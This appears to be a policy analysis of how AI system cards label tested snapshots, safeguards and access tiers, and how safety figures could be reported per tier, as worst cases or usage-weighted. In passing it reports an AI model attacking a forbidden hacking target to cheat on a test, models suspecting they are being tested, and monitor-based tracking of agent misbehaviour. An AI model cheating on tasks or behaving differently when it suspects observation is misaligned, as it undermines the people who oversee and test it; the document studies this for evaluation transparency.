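A developer that tests several snapshots could report only the highest score. Anthropic tests multiple snapshots when it assesses catastrophic risk, and bases its decision on the release candidates and the trend during training. But it doesn't label any score in the biological, chemical or cyber sections as the highest over several snapshots. The most similar score is from the training-speed test, where Anthropic takes one model's fastest valid time in each of about 30 trials and averages them.

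Using the highest score from a capability test is cautious because it reduces the risk of missing an ability that appeared in only one snapshot. It also tends to overstate ability, because random variation raises some scores. If five snapshots are equally capable and random error in each score has a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. That bias is acceptable if the developer discloses how many snapshots it tested, but the highest score may not describe the released snapshot.

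Reporting the highest score on a safeguard test would be incautious, because a higher score means the model refused more harmful requests. The developer should report the score for the released configuration, or the lowest score if it wants a conservative figure.

### What OpenAI turned off when it tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 gave its main results for two variants and put the others in an appendix. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the main differences between tests are in the safeguards. OpenAI turned system-level protections off for many tests and left them on for others:

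| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards | Settings that OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | Trained refusals on | A second score counts refusals as successes |
| Harmful requests | No system-level safeguards | Deliberately difficult examples |
| Requests from under-18s | Under-18 protections on | Deliberately difficult examples |
| Jailbreaks | No production safeguards | Number of attempts, for adaptive attacks |
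| Prompt injection, by the testing firm Gray Swan | Safeguards on | 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| Respecting restrictions | No system-level safeguards | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Unintended actions at work | Both with and without a confirmation policy | Simulated workplace software |

OpenAI says it tests the model on harmful requests without the outer safeguards to ensure that the model's own behaviour meets its standards. This is reasonable, since a classifier could otherwise hide a regression in the model. But the results describe only one layer of the product, as OpenAI repeatedly warns. It says that classifiers make jailbreaks much harder in production, and that its deception tests left out a standard prompt it uses in all its own products.

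The workplace test is the clearest example because OpenAI reports results with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask before acting, in one table. The test measured how often a model caused harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, while using workplace software. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it. Both comparisons are fair, but only the one with the policy describes what users get by default.

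Reasoning effort also varies between OpenAI's cards. The original GPT-5.6 card shows how performance changes with effort. For Astra, OpenAI reports several results on respecting restrictions at maximum effort, but it ran the safety tests in its August update for GPT-5.6 at the lowest setting. Low effort is suitable for estimating everyday behaviour, while high effort is suitable for finding problems in long, difficult tasks. Differences between the two sets of results may therefore reflect the effort setting as well as the model.

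OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning switched off, a setting it had no current plans to make available. It found that Astra could do much more in this setting than earlier models could, which matters because hidden thinking is harder to monitor. ARC Prize's scores for Astra at "none" apparently describe the same setting, so customers may not be able to reproduce them.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

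In biological tests, Anthropic tries to remove refusals by using a helpful-only version of the model. For Astra, OpenAI instead kept the trained refusals and published two scores. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a success, and OpenAI calls it a conservative upper bound.

The choice can decide whether a model passes a threshold. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% without the adjustment and 90.00% with it. These scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. If Astra had done as well on those 16 questions as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the baseline. But the 16 could be harder or easier than the rest, and only testing a version that answers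 them would show whether the model exceeds the baseline.

The adjustment also makes trends misleading. A new model's adjusted score can rise if it refuses more questions than the old model but has the same knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Astra's scores jumped mostly for this reason.

The two methods make it hard to compare the companies' results. Both companies used what appears to be the same virology test from SecureBio, on which experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic reports 56% for Mythos 5, using a helpful-only snapshot. OpenAI's unadjusted score for Astra is nearly the same, at 55.78%, but Astra refused some questions. Counting those refusals as correct raises its score to 63.11%. Astra may therefore be better at virology than Mythos 5, unless the companies' implementations of the test differ in some other way.

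Neither adjusted scores nor tests of helpful-only versions show everything a model can do. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound because better elicitation might bring out more capability. The adjusted score is an upper bound only on the effect of refusals in that test.

### Which version of Astra is good at hacking?

Press reports can describe a public product alongside test results from a less restricted configuration. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* states that the released Astra is limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and that OpenAI has blocked exploit creation for now. It also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both hacking benchmarks, but does not specify which configuration was tested.

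The 100% score presumably comes from a version without the public restrictions, since a model that refused to create exploits could hardly get a perfect score on a test of creating them. Even so, comparing it with Mythos 5's 78% on the same benchmark is risky. Anthropic used the benchmark's standard harness with all safeguards off, and warns that other companies' published scores may come from different conditions.

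OpenAI carefully labels the configuration it used for one hacking test of Astra. It gave models very hard ExploitGym problems and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby to see whether they would cheat. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without cyber safeguards and states that the results do not describe normal production use.

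OpenAI has published a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, whereas Anthropic covers Fable and Mythos in one card. Separate cards are easier to keep up to date, but readers have to compare two documents to see what the extra access changes, and they may not be able to if the tests or settings differ.

### Testing on real traffic

Despite their name, OpenAI's Production Benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, because their conversations are based on difficult cases from real use, especially ones that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. OpenAI therefore warns that error rates on them are not representative of average traffic. Its test of factual errors has the same limitation because it uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a mistake.

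OpenAI came closer to measuring ordinary use with what it calls deployment simulation. The aim was to estimate how often Astra would misbehave as a coding agent inside the company. It worked as follows:

1. OpenAI collected past tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It used those in which an agent had called at least one tool and OpenAI could restore the conversation and files.
2. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new last turn. Each model used the production version of the Codex software and its own system prompt.
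3. Another AI model imitated the tools' responses, so that the agents could not affect real systems.
4. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The gap of 39 is unlikely to be chance, since random variation would typically produce a gap of about 10 if the flags were independent.

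The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. OpenAI showed an AI judge the original last turn and Astra's simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, but Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3 when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model said it suspected one.

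The method is useful because it lets a developer try an unreleased model on work that people actually do. It is also quite specific about the software and system prompt. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and a single new turn can't show how a long task would develop. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging internal risk than for directly measuring external safety. A similar simulation with a random sample of customers' requests would be much more informative about the product, but it would raise harder privacy questions.

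### Common practice and reasons for leaving things out

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders test versions that differ from the final product. Anthropic gave UK AISI early snapshots of Mythos 5 for hacking tests and gave METR a pre-release snapshot for tests of AI research ability. Apollo Research had three days to run alignment tests on what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. Early testing is often unavoidable if the results are to inform the release decision, but developers could still repeat a small part of each test on the final snapshot to check that the earlier one was representative.

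Of these two cards, only Anthropic's states at the start which snapshot its results come from by default and gives side-by-side scores for the API and the consumer site. OpenAI replays a large set of real tasks, which Anthropic does not do. Neither card gives full results for each access tier, or an average weighted by how many people use each tier.

The developers give several reasons for leaving out results or detail. Anthropic says it may analyse a danger threshold in less depth once it has adopted the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require, since whether the model crosses it then matters less to the overall assessment. It leaves out Fable's hacking scores because it expects them to match Opus 4.8's, and it has no claude.ai scores for Mythos because it doesn't offer Mythos there. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both dropped tests on which recent models score too well for the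 results to be informative. OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card "to reduce confusion".

Most of these are fair reasons for not running or publishing a particular test, but they don't explain why a published result should go unlabeled. Anthropic could have added "earlier helpful-only snapshot" beside the 0.77 and "with reminders" beside the 10.75 without running another test or revealing anything new, because both facts are already elsewhere in the card.

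## Can an outsider match a published result to the model in use?

Outsiders can usually find the system card for a model they use, but they can't confirm that its results describe the snapshot and safeguards they are using. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine developers and found none that gave the public a way to check. Only Anthropic tied any of its safety results to a fixed model identifier, and it didn't do so for all of them. Researchers have written reporting standards that call for better labels, but developers don't have to follow them.

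### What a complete label would include

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist grades only the report, so a developer can get full marks for a clear account of a poor test.

Three of its 28 criteria cover most of a configuration:

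- **Version.** The report must specify the "exact model version(s) tested" and whether any of them is identical to the released one. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, it gets full credit only if it also estimates how their abilities differ from the released model's. A brief qualitative estimate is enough.
- **Safeguards.** The report must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried, or why they didn't.
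- **Elicitation.** The report must describe the prompts, sampling method, tools and scaffolding. Full credit also requires limits on time or tokens, and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

Another STREAM criterion covers alternative test conditions, such as weaker safeguards or different tools. It comes the closest to requiring a score for more than one configuration, but a developer that ran no such tests can still get full credit by explaining why.

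Developers may describe their versions once for the whole report, but they must label each evaluation with the version they used. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 would probably do well on describing versions but badly on labeling evaluations, because Anthropic disclosed the earlier helpful-only snapshot but attributed that snapshot's virology scores to "Claude Mythos 5".

Exact labels also make selective testing harder. McCaslin and colleagues cite research finding that companies tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. They worry that developers might do something similar with safety tests.

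A label is useful even when the developer tests a helpful-only version, which seems the most cautious choice. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than in its helpful-only version on two chemical and biological tests, although removing safeguards would be expected to raise scores or leave them unchanged. Removing the refusals may have damaged some of the model's other abilities. Readers therefore need to know when a helpful-only score is the only one they have, because it may not be the model's highest.

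Some of these details could help attackers. STREAM lets developers withhold such details from the public if they share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives similar but much briefer advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It advises evaluators to specify, among other things, "the model or system configurations being tested".

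### How reports compare with the standards

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison. None of the reports fully described elicitation for any test.

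Reporting quality also varied within a single document. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had accurately stated which format it used, but few readers would have known that the easier format could hide a difference between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after the o3 report came out.

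These reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 gives the time and token limits for its RNA design test, the kind of detail STREAM requires for full credit.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) covered far more results in much less depth. They built a public tool that combines about 102,000 results from developers, leaderboards and outside testers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. The tool checks whether each result comes with the settings needed to reproduce it, such as temperature, maximum length, prompt template and reasoning mode.

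At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outside parties had both reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none. Some of this gap may exist because the tool takes its results from a community repository, which could lack settings that a developer disclosed in a PDF.

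Checks of published scores are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The cause could be different settings, different snapshots or mistakes, and readers can't tell which if the settings are missing.

The tool identifies benchmarks much more precisely than models. In one example, Ghosh and colleagues trace the claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" down through five levels to the exact set of questions and the scoring rule, but the model is still identified only by its family name, "GPT-5". The tool also groups labels such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as names for one model. This allows comparison of results from different sources, but it could also hide a change of snapshot, because "gpt-4" is a general name and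 "gpt-4-0613" is a particular version. None of the main settings records whether a classifier was on.

### What nine developers let the public check

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates scorecard examines the link between a published result and the model people use. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One author answered 29 questions about each company from its public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and the other then audited the evidence.

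| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version labels in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a snapshot that won't change | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each general name refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A fixed identifier for the snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, partly |
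| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these developers publish serious tests, and six document substantial new testing for major releases. But they rarely publish the small amount of information needed to match those tests to the model in use.

General names, or aliases, make it harder to match a result to a model because developers can point them at new models. DeepSeek has used the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over 19 months it used it for ten documented releases. An undated safety score for "deepseek-chat" could describe any of them. Aliases let customers get improvements without changing their software. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, so a customer who knew the date of a test could work out which model was probably tested.

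Other changes are harder to follow. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but they use it mainly for launches and prices. Only two flag changes relevant to safety, such as a new refusal policy. All nine apply their usage policies to the whole service rather than to particular versions, so nobody can look up which policy a tested snapshot was meant to enforce.

Chatbots are the least transparent product. Seven of the nine developers run one, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses at a given time. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. An outside researcher who tests a model through the API therefore can't be sure that the results apply to the chatbot. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, handled long conversations about self-harm far better on claude.ai than through the API.

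Anthropic got partial credit for naming the snapshot it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each full model identifier has referred to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic states in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. A reader can therefore match the ordinary safety results to the released model more confidently than some of the results that matter most for catastrophic risk.

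Whether Anthropic also deserves credit for traceability depends on how strictly one applies the criterion. In their scoring notes, Abraham and Bucknall award credit if an outsider can use public information to connect the model in the API to a published evaluation. Someone who trusts Anthropic's labels can arguably do that for most results on Opus 4.7. But elsewhere in the paper they set a stricter test, which all nine developers fail. It requires evidence that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match the tested ones, because the model name in an API response is only the developer's own claim.

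A developer could meet the looser version of the criterion by adding a line to its system card, but meeting the stricter version requires a technical means of checking, such as the content hashes that the hosting company Replicate already uses.

### Tracing a GPT-5 result

OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study, and its results still can't be traced. Suppose a company has built a homework app on GPT-5 and wants to know how well the model resists jailbreaks. It would proceed roughly as follows:

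1. The company checks its software and finds that it requests "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a dated snapshot in OpenAI's API.
2. It opens the GPT-5 system card and finds separate results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", the slower reasoning model and the fast one.
3. It looks for the dated snapshot that each name refers to, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

The company can't trace the model any further. It could guess that a snapshot from August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, is one of the two models in the card, but it would still have to guess which one. In the jailbreak tests on non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe output about 13 times as often as the reasoning model, so using the wrong model's result would badly distort the company's estimate.

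Even a correct guess would identify only the weights. The company would also need to know whether OpenAI tested them with the same system prompt and classifiers that apply to the app. An API response doesn't contain that information. The company could run its own tests instead, but OpenAI's terms restrict some competitive uses, which might discourage benchmarking.

Someone using GPT-5 in ChatGPT would have even less information, because OpenAI didn't disclose which snapshots the router chose between. Until OpenAI published its late addendum on the October 2025 update, a user who looked up GPT-5's results on emotional distress would have found figures for a model that ChatGPT no longer used by default.

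OpenAI could have avoided the first problem with a two-row table listing the dated snapshot for each name in the card. The table would be unlikely to reveal anything sensitive, since customers already use the dated names to request the model.

### The same model on different hosts

Many customers access a model through a hosting service, such as AWS Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, rather than from its developer. Abraham and Bucknall studied seven of these services and found several ways that models with the same name can differ between them.

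Azure screens GPT-5 models with a content filter that is on by default and that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Azure can therefore block a request that OpenAI's API would answer, so a refusal rate that OpenAI measured on its own API would not apply to Azure.

**Numerical precision.** A host can save memory by storing each of a model's weights less precisely, which is called quantization. A 16-bit format allows 65,536 values for each weight, while a 4-bit format allows only 16, although hosts usually store a scaling factor for each group of weights to reduce the rounding error. Quantization can change a model's answers and, in principle, whether it refuses requests it was trained to refuse.

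Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model. It runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq hosts the same weights but doesn't state the precision. Groq may well use the same format, but its customers can't tell whether a test on Together AI applies to the model they use.

**Retirement dates.** Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days, until September 10. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another 11 months. If a developer improves its safeguards in the meantime and tests them only on its current models, the results do not cover the old model that customers are still using.

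Abraham and Bucknall don't compare safety scores for the same model on two hosts, so it is unclear how much these differences matter in practice. A default filter could easily have a large effect on how many harmful requests succeed. The effect of precision is harder to predict and may often be small.

Their scores for the hosts don't help much either, because only four questions are specific to hosts and six of the seven hosts scored three out of four.

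A customer can read about the model in the developer's system card and about the filter in the host's documentation. But unless someone has tested the two together, there may be no published result for the configuration the customer is paying for.

### How reliable is the scorecard?

The scorecard measures only what the public can see. OpenAI presumably knows which snapshot produced each number in the GPT-5 card and could tell a regulator. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Their findings show that outsiders have to rely on the developer's word, but not whether developers keep good records.

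The scoring also depended heavily on one person's judgement. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This check is useful, but someone who has already seen a score is more likely to agree with it than someone who scores the evidence without seeing it. Nobody rescored the developers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree.

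The results also give two counts of the developers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models, four in the text and three in the code beside it. The difference doesn't affect the main argument, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any count being exact.

The zeros are more reliable than the other counts. Whenever every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and appendices for a counterexample. They could have missed one, but reasonable people are much less likely to disagree about whether something exists than about whether a changelog is detailed enough.

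The total scores are the least useful part for anyone interested in safety results, because only 7 of the 37 points are for linking safety evaluations to model versions. A developer could score 81% without earning any of those 7. OpenAI came first with 23 points, or 62.2%. Cohere earned a slightly higher share of the points that applied to it, 62.9%, even though it doesn't give fixed identifiers for the snapshots it tested. Meta came last with 8 points, which may be partly because its API had a waiting list for some of the study, making several criteria hard to verify.

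The paper came out in August 2026, but the researchers accessed much of the documentation in May, before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The cards for those models suggest the pattern has continued, since only Anthropic's card states which snapshot its results come from by default.

### Do other transparency measures find the same gaps?

Other measures partly agree with the scorecard, but they differ in how much attention they pay to configurations.

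In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how seven developers reported their tests for dangerous capabilities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing a helpful-only version, and only they described the tools and the number of attempts. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned none of these details. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no such tests.

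Even the two most open developers used different settings. For one type of hacking challenge, Anthropic counted a success if the model solved the task at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would score about 46% under OpenAI's rule and 79% under Anthropic's. Both companies disclosed their rule, so a careful reader could see that the scores aren't directly comparable.

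At least one of the seven, xAI, has since become more open. Abraham and Bucknall credit it with publishing numerical safety results, including results from tests of malicious use in several languages for Grok 4.1.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated some developers much more favourably because it scored the documentation of 50 models mainly on which subjects it covered. Safety topics such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and cyber risk had the most weight. Naming the model's version was worth 2% of the score, and describing how versions had changed 1%. No item covered which version the developer had tested or which safeguards were on, so a developer could get nearly full marks for a long system card with no configuration labels.

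This explains why the two rankings differ so much. xAI and Anthropic each scored about 80% in the Atlas, but only 40.5% and 54.1% on the Silent Updates scorecard. The largest gaps the Atlas found were subjects missing from the documents, especially deception, hallucinations and child safety. Its scores are also rougher, because three language models read the documents and voted on how complete each part was. The scoring is easy to repeat because it cost less than $3 in total, but it does not replace a careful reading.

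The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, agrees more closely with the scorecard. According to Abraham and Bucknall, its 2025 edition found that developers' disclosure after a model is in use was one of the weakest areas. The index covers a much wider range of subjects, so it supports the general finding about updates more than the specific one about tested snapshots.

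Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a fixed snapshot and can record exactly which one it is, but there may be no useful safety result to match it to. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, and about three-quarters had fields for safety information. But many developers gave only a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing how they had tested the model or what kind of attack defeated its safeguards.

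## What would per-tier, worst-case and usage-weighted figures each show?

Per-tier figures show how safe each product is, a worst-case figure shows how unsafe the least safe configuration is, and a usage-weighted figure is an average that gives the most-used products the most weight. Depending on which figure it chose, a developer could truthfully report from the same set of tests that its model complies with 30% of harmful requests or with less than 1%.

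Let *r*ᵢ be the result for tier *i*, such as the share of harmful test requests that it complies with. Let *w*ᵢ be that tier's share of use, so that the shares add up to 1. The three rules are then:

- per-tier reporting gives the whole list, *r*₁, *r*₂, ..., *r*ₙ;
- worst-case reporting gives the highest value on the list, max(*r*₁, *r*₂, ..., *r*ₙ);
- usage-weighted reporting gives the sum *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

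### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers one model through consumer chat, an API and a programme for vetted cybersecurity specialists. The developer sends the same harmful requests to each tier and also measures how often each tier refuses legitimate requests. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tier | Share of requests | Harmful test requests complied with | Legitimate requests refused |
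|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 90% | 0.5% | 6% |
| API | 9% | 2% | 3% |
| Vetted specialists | 1% | 30% | 0.5% |

The worst case for harmful requests is 30%, from the vetted tier. The usage-weighted figure is 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.93%. The vetted tier handles 1% of requests but contributes almost a third of the usage-weighted figure.

The 0.93% is the share of the test requests that would succeed if people spread them across the tiers in the same proportions as ordinary requests, which real attackers are unlikely to do. It doesn't mean that nearly 1% of the model's answers are harmful, because the developer sent only harmful requests and most real ones are harmless.

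The weighted figure can also change when every configuration stays the same. If the vetted tier grows to 5% of requests and chat falls to 86%, the figure rises to 2.11%. If the developer also cut each tier's compliance rate by a fifth, the figure would still be 1.69%, so the model would look worse even though every tier had become safer. Such growth is quite likely. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders, it said it planned to expand access through a broader programme.

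The usage-weighted figure can also fall even if no tier improves. If chat traffic grew tenfold and the other tiers stayed the same size, the figure would drop to 0.55%, so a developer could improve its published number by giving away more of its consumer product.

The harm figures also leave out refusals of legitimate requests. The weighted refusal rate is about 5.7%, nearly all of it from chat. Suppose the developer makes chat stricter, so that it complies with 0.2% of harmful requests but refuses 12% of legitimate ones. The weighted harm figure falls from 0.93% to 0.66%, while the weighted refusal rate nearly doubles to 11.1%. A reader who saw only the harm figure would not know that refusals had increased. The worst-case harm figure would not change, because it comes from a different tier.

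Publishing the worst value of each rate would not solve this. The highest compliance rate (30%) and the highest refusal rate (6%) belong to different tiers, so no product that customers can buy has both.

### Separate results for each tier

The best published argument for reporting results separately comes from research on fairness. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B is 90% accurate overall. The paper also points out that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age.

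Barocas and colleagues wrote about groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to access tiers. Tiers are easier in one respect, because a developer knows which tier a request came from, whereas evaluators often have to guess someone's race or gender.

Separate results are worth reporting only if they differ substantially, and *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) suggests that they can. In that study, 34 models answered 200 radiology questions under six deployment conditions. The condition explained 43%, 45% and 38% of the variation in three measures of performance, while the model's family explained only 9%, 8% and 17%. However, these were multiple-choice questions, not attempts at misuse, and Gringras found that scaffolds explained very little of the variation in his tests. The effect of a deployment condition therefore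 appears to depend on the condition and the test.

The main problem with per-tier reporting is that a tier is only one part of a configuration. With 3 tiers, 4 levels of reasoning effort, 2 tool settings and 5 system prompts, there are 120 combinations. Automated tests could probably cover them all, since 500 requests for each would produce 60,000 answers, about as many as Gringras scored. But if experts spent roughly 100 hours attacking each combination, as Trajectory Labs did with Opus 5, the work would take 12,000 hours, or about six years full-time for one person.

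A developer could instead start from a standard configuration and change one factor at a time, which would take 11 tests. This works well if the factors don't interact, but sometimes they do. Barocas and colleagues describe a study in which software that guesses people's gender from photographs made more errors on women with darker skin than on women in general or people with darker skin in general. Separate results by gender and by skin tone would both have understated the problem. Similarly, a model might be safe at low reasoning effort in chat and at high effort with tools, but unsafe at low effort with tools.

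Some settings probably don't need their own row. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), changing how a model generates its answers had little effect on overall jailbreak success. For eight of the models, including GPT-4o mini, the rate varied by less than 1.5 percentage points. But results for individual prompts were only moderately consistent across settings, and the paper cites earlier work where such changes raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to over 95%. A developer should therefore check that a setting makes little difference before leaving it out.

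Few people would read 120 results, even if testing were free. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) notes that differences are hard to judge by eye when there are many groups, and that people need some kind of summary. The worst case is the simplest summary for anyone worried about misuse.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

A dangerous tier can't disappear among safe ones in a worst-case figure, which is the rule's great advantage over an average. But a developer has to say what the figure is the worst *of*. There are at least three possibilities:

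- **Over the tiers on offer.** In the worked example this is 30%. It shows how much the least restricted customers can get.
- **Over the settings a user can choose.** A tier may be safe at its default setting and much less safe at another.
- **With safeguards removed.** This is what a capability test on a helpful-only version measures.

A model's worst setting can be one that uses less computing power. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models notice a harmful request they must piece together from a long text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b responded safely much more often at high reasoning effort than at low. A tester who chose maximum effort to bring out the model's abilities would have missed the setting where it refused least reliably. Under prompt injection, extended reasoning had opposite effects on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so a developer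 can't decide in advance which setting to test.

Users also choose how many times to ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely wording. After 10,000 tries per request with normal randomness, it had helped at least once on 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries, but less safe after 1,000.

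With unlimited attempts, the worst-case figure for many models would be close to 100%, which is not very useful. A sensible figure has to assume a limit, such as the number of attempts an attacker could make before the developer detected them and closed the account.

A model with its safeguards removed should comply with nearly every request, so its compliance rate is uninformative. The useful result is its capability score, and the EU Code already requires signatories to include this version in their risk assessment.

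### Why a worst-case figure can mislead

Testing more configurations can only leave the reported worst case unchanged or make it worse. A developer that tests three configurations may report a better figure than a more careful rival that tests 120, even if their models are identical. Without a list of the configurations tested, readers can't tell whether a good figure comes from a safe model or from limited testing.

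A long search also finds more flukes, as does taking the highest score over several snapshots. Lum and colleagues show that summaries based on the highest and lowest group scores exaggerate the differences between groups, especially when some groups are small. In one income dataset, differences in a model's performance that had looked statistically significant no longer did once the researchers corrected for noise.

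Suppose all 120 configurations have a true compliance rate of 2% on harmful requests, and the developer sends 200 requests to each. By chance alone, the highest measured rate will be about 5% on average. With 2,000 requests each, it will be just under 3%. A better method is to use one batch of requests to find the worst configuration and a fresh batch to measure it, since luck in the first batch doesn't carry over to the second.

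All tiers have to be graded the same way for their figures to be comparable. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), an AI model graded other models' answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, and the range was more than 13 points for four of the six models tested. If two teams graded two tiers with different instructions, the "worst" tier might just be the one with the stricter grader.

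The hardest problem is that a high compliance rate can be intentional. In some GPT-5.5 tiers, OpenAI relaxes its classifiers so that vetted defenders can do authorised security work. A request to write an exploit may be routine for a penetration tester, while the same request from a stranger may be part of an attack.

The 30% in the worked example could therefore mean that the tier is mostly working as intended. If 29 of the 30 points came from exploit work that the tier exists to support, only one point would be a failure, and the API would have the worst result at 2%. A fair worst-case figure needs a separate set of requests that no tier should answer, such as help with attacking a hospital. For all other requests, the developer should explain which ones each tier allows and why it trusts that tier's users.

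A crude worst-case rule would also give developers an incentive to close such tiers. Closing the vetted programme would cut the developer's figure from 30% to 2%, but defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do.

### What an average can and can't show

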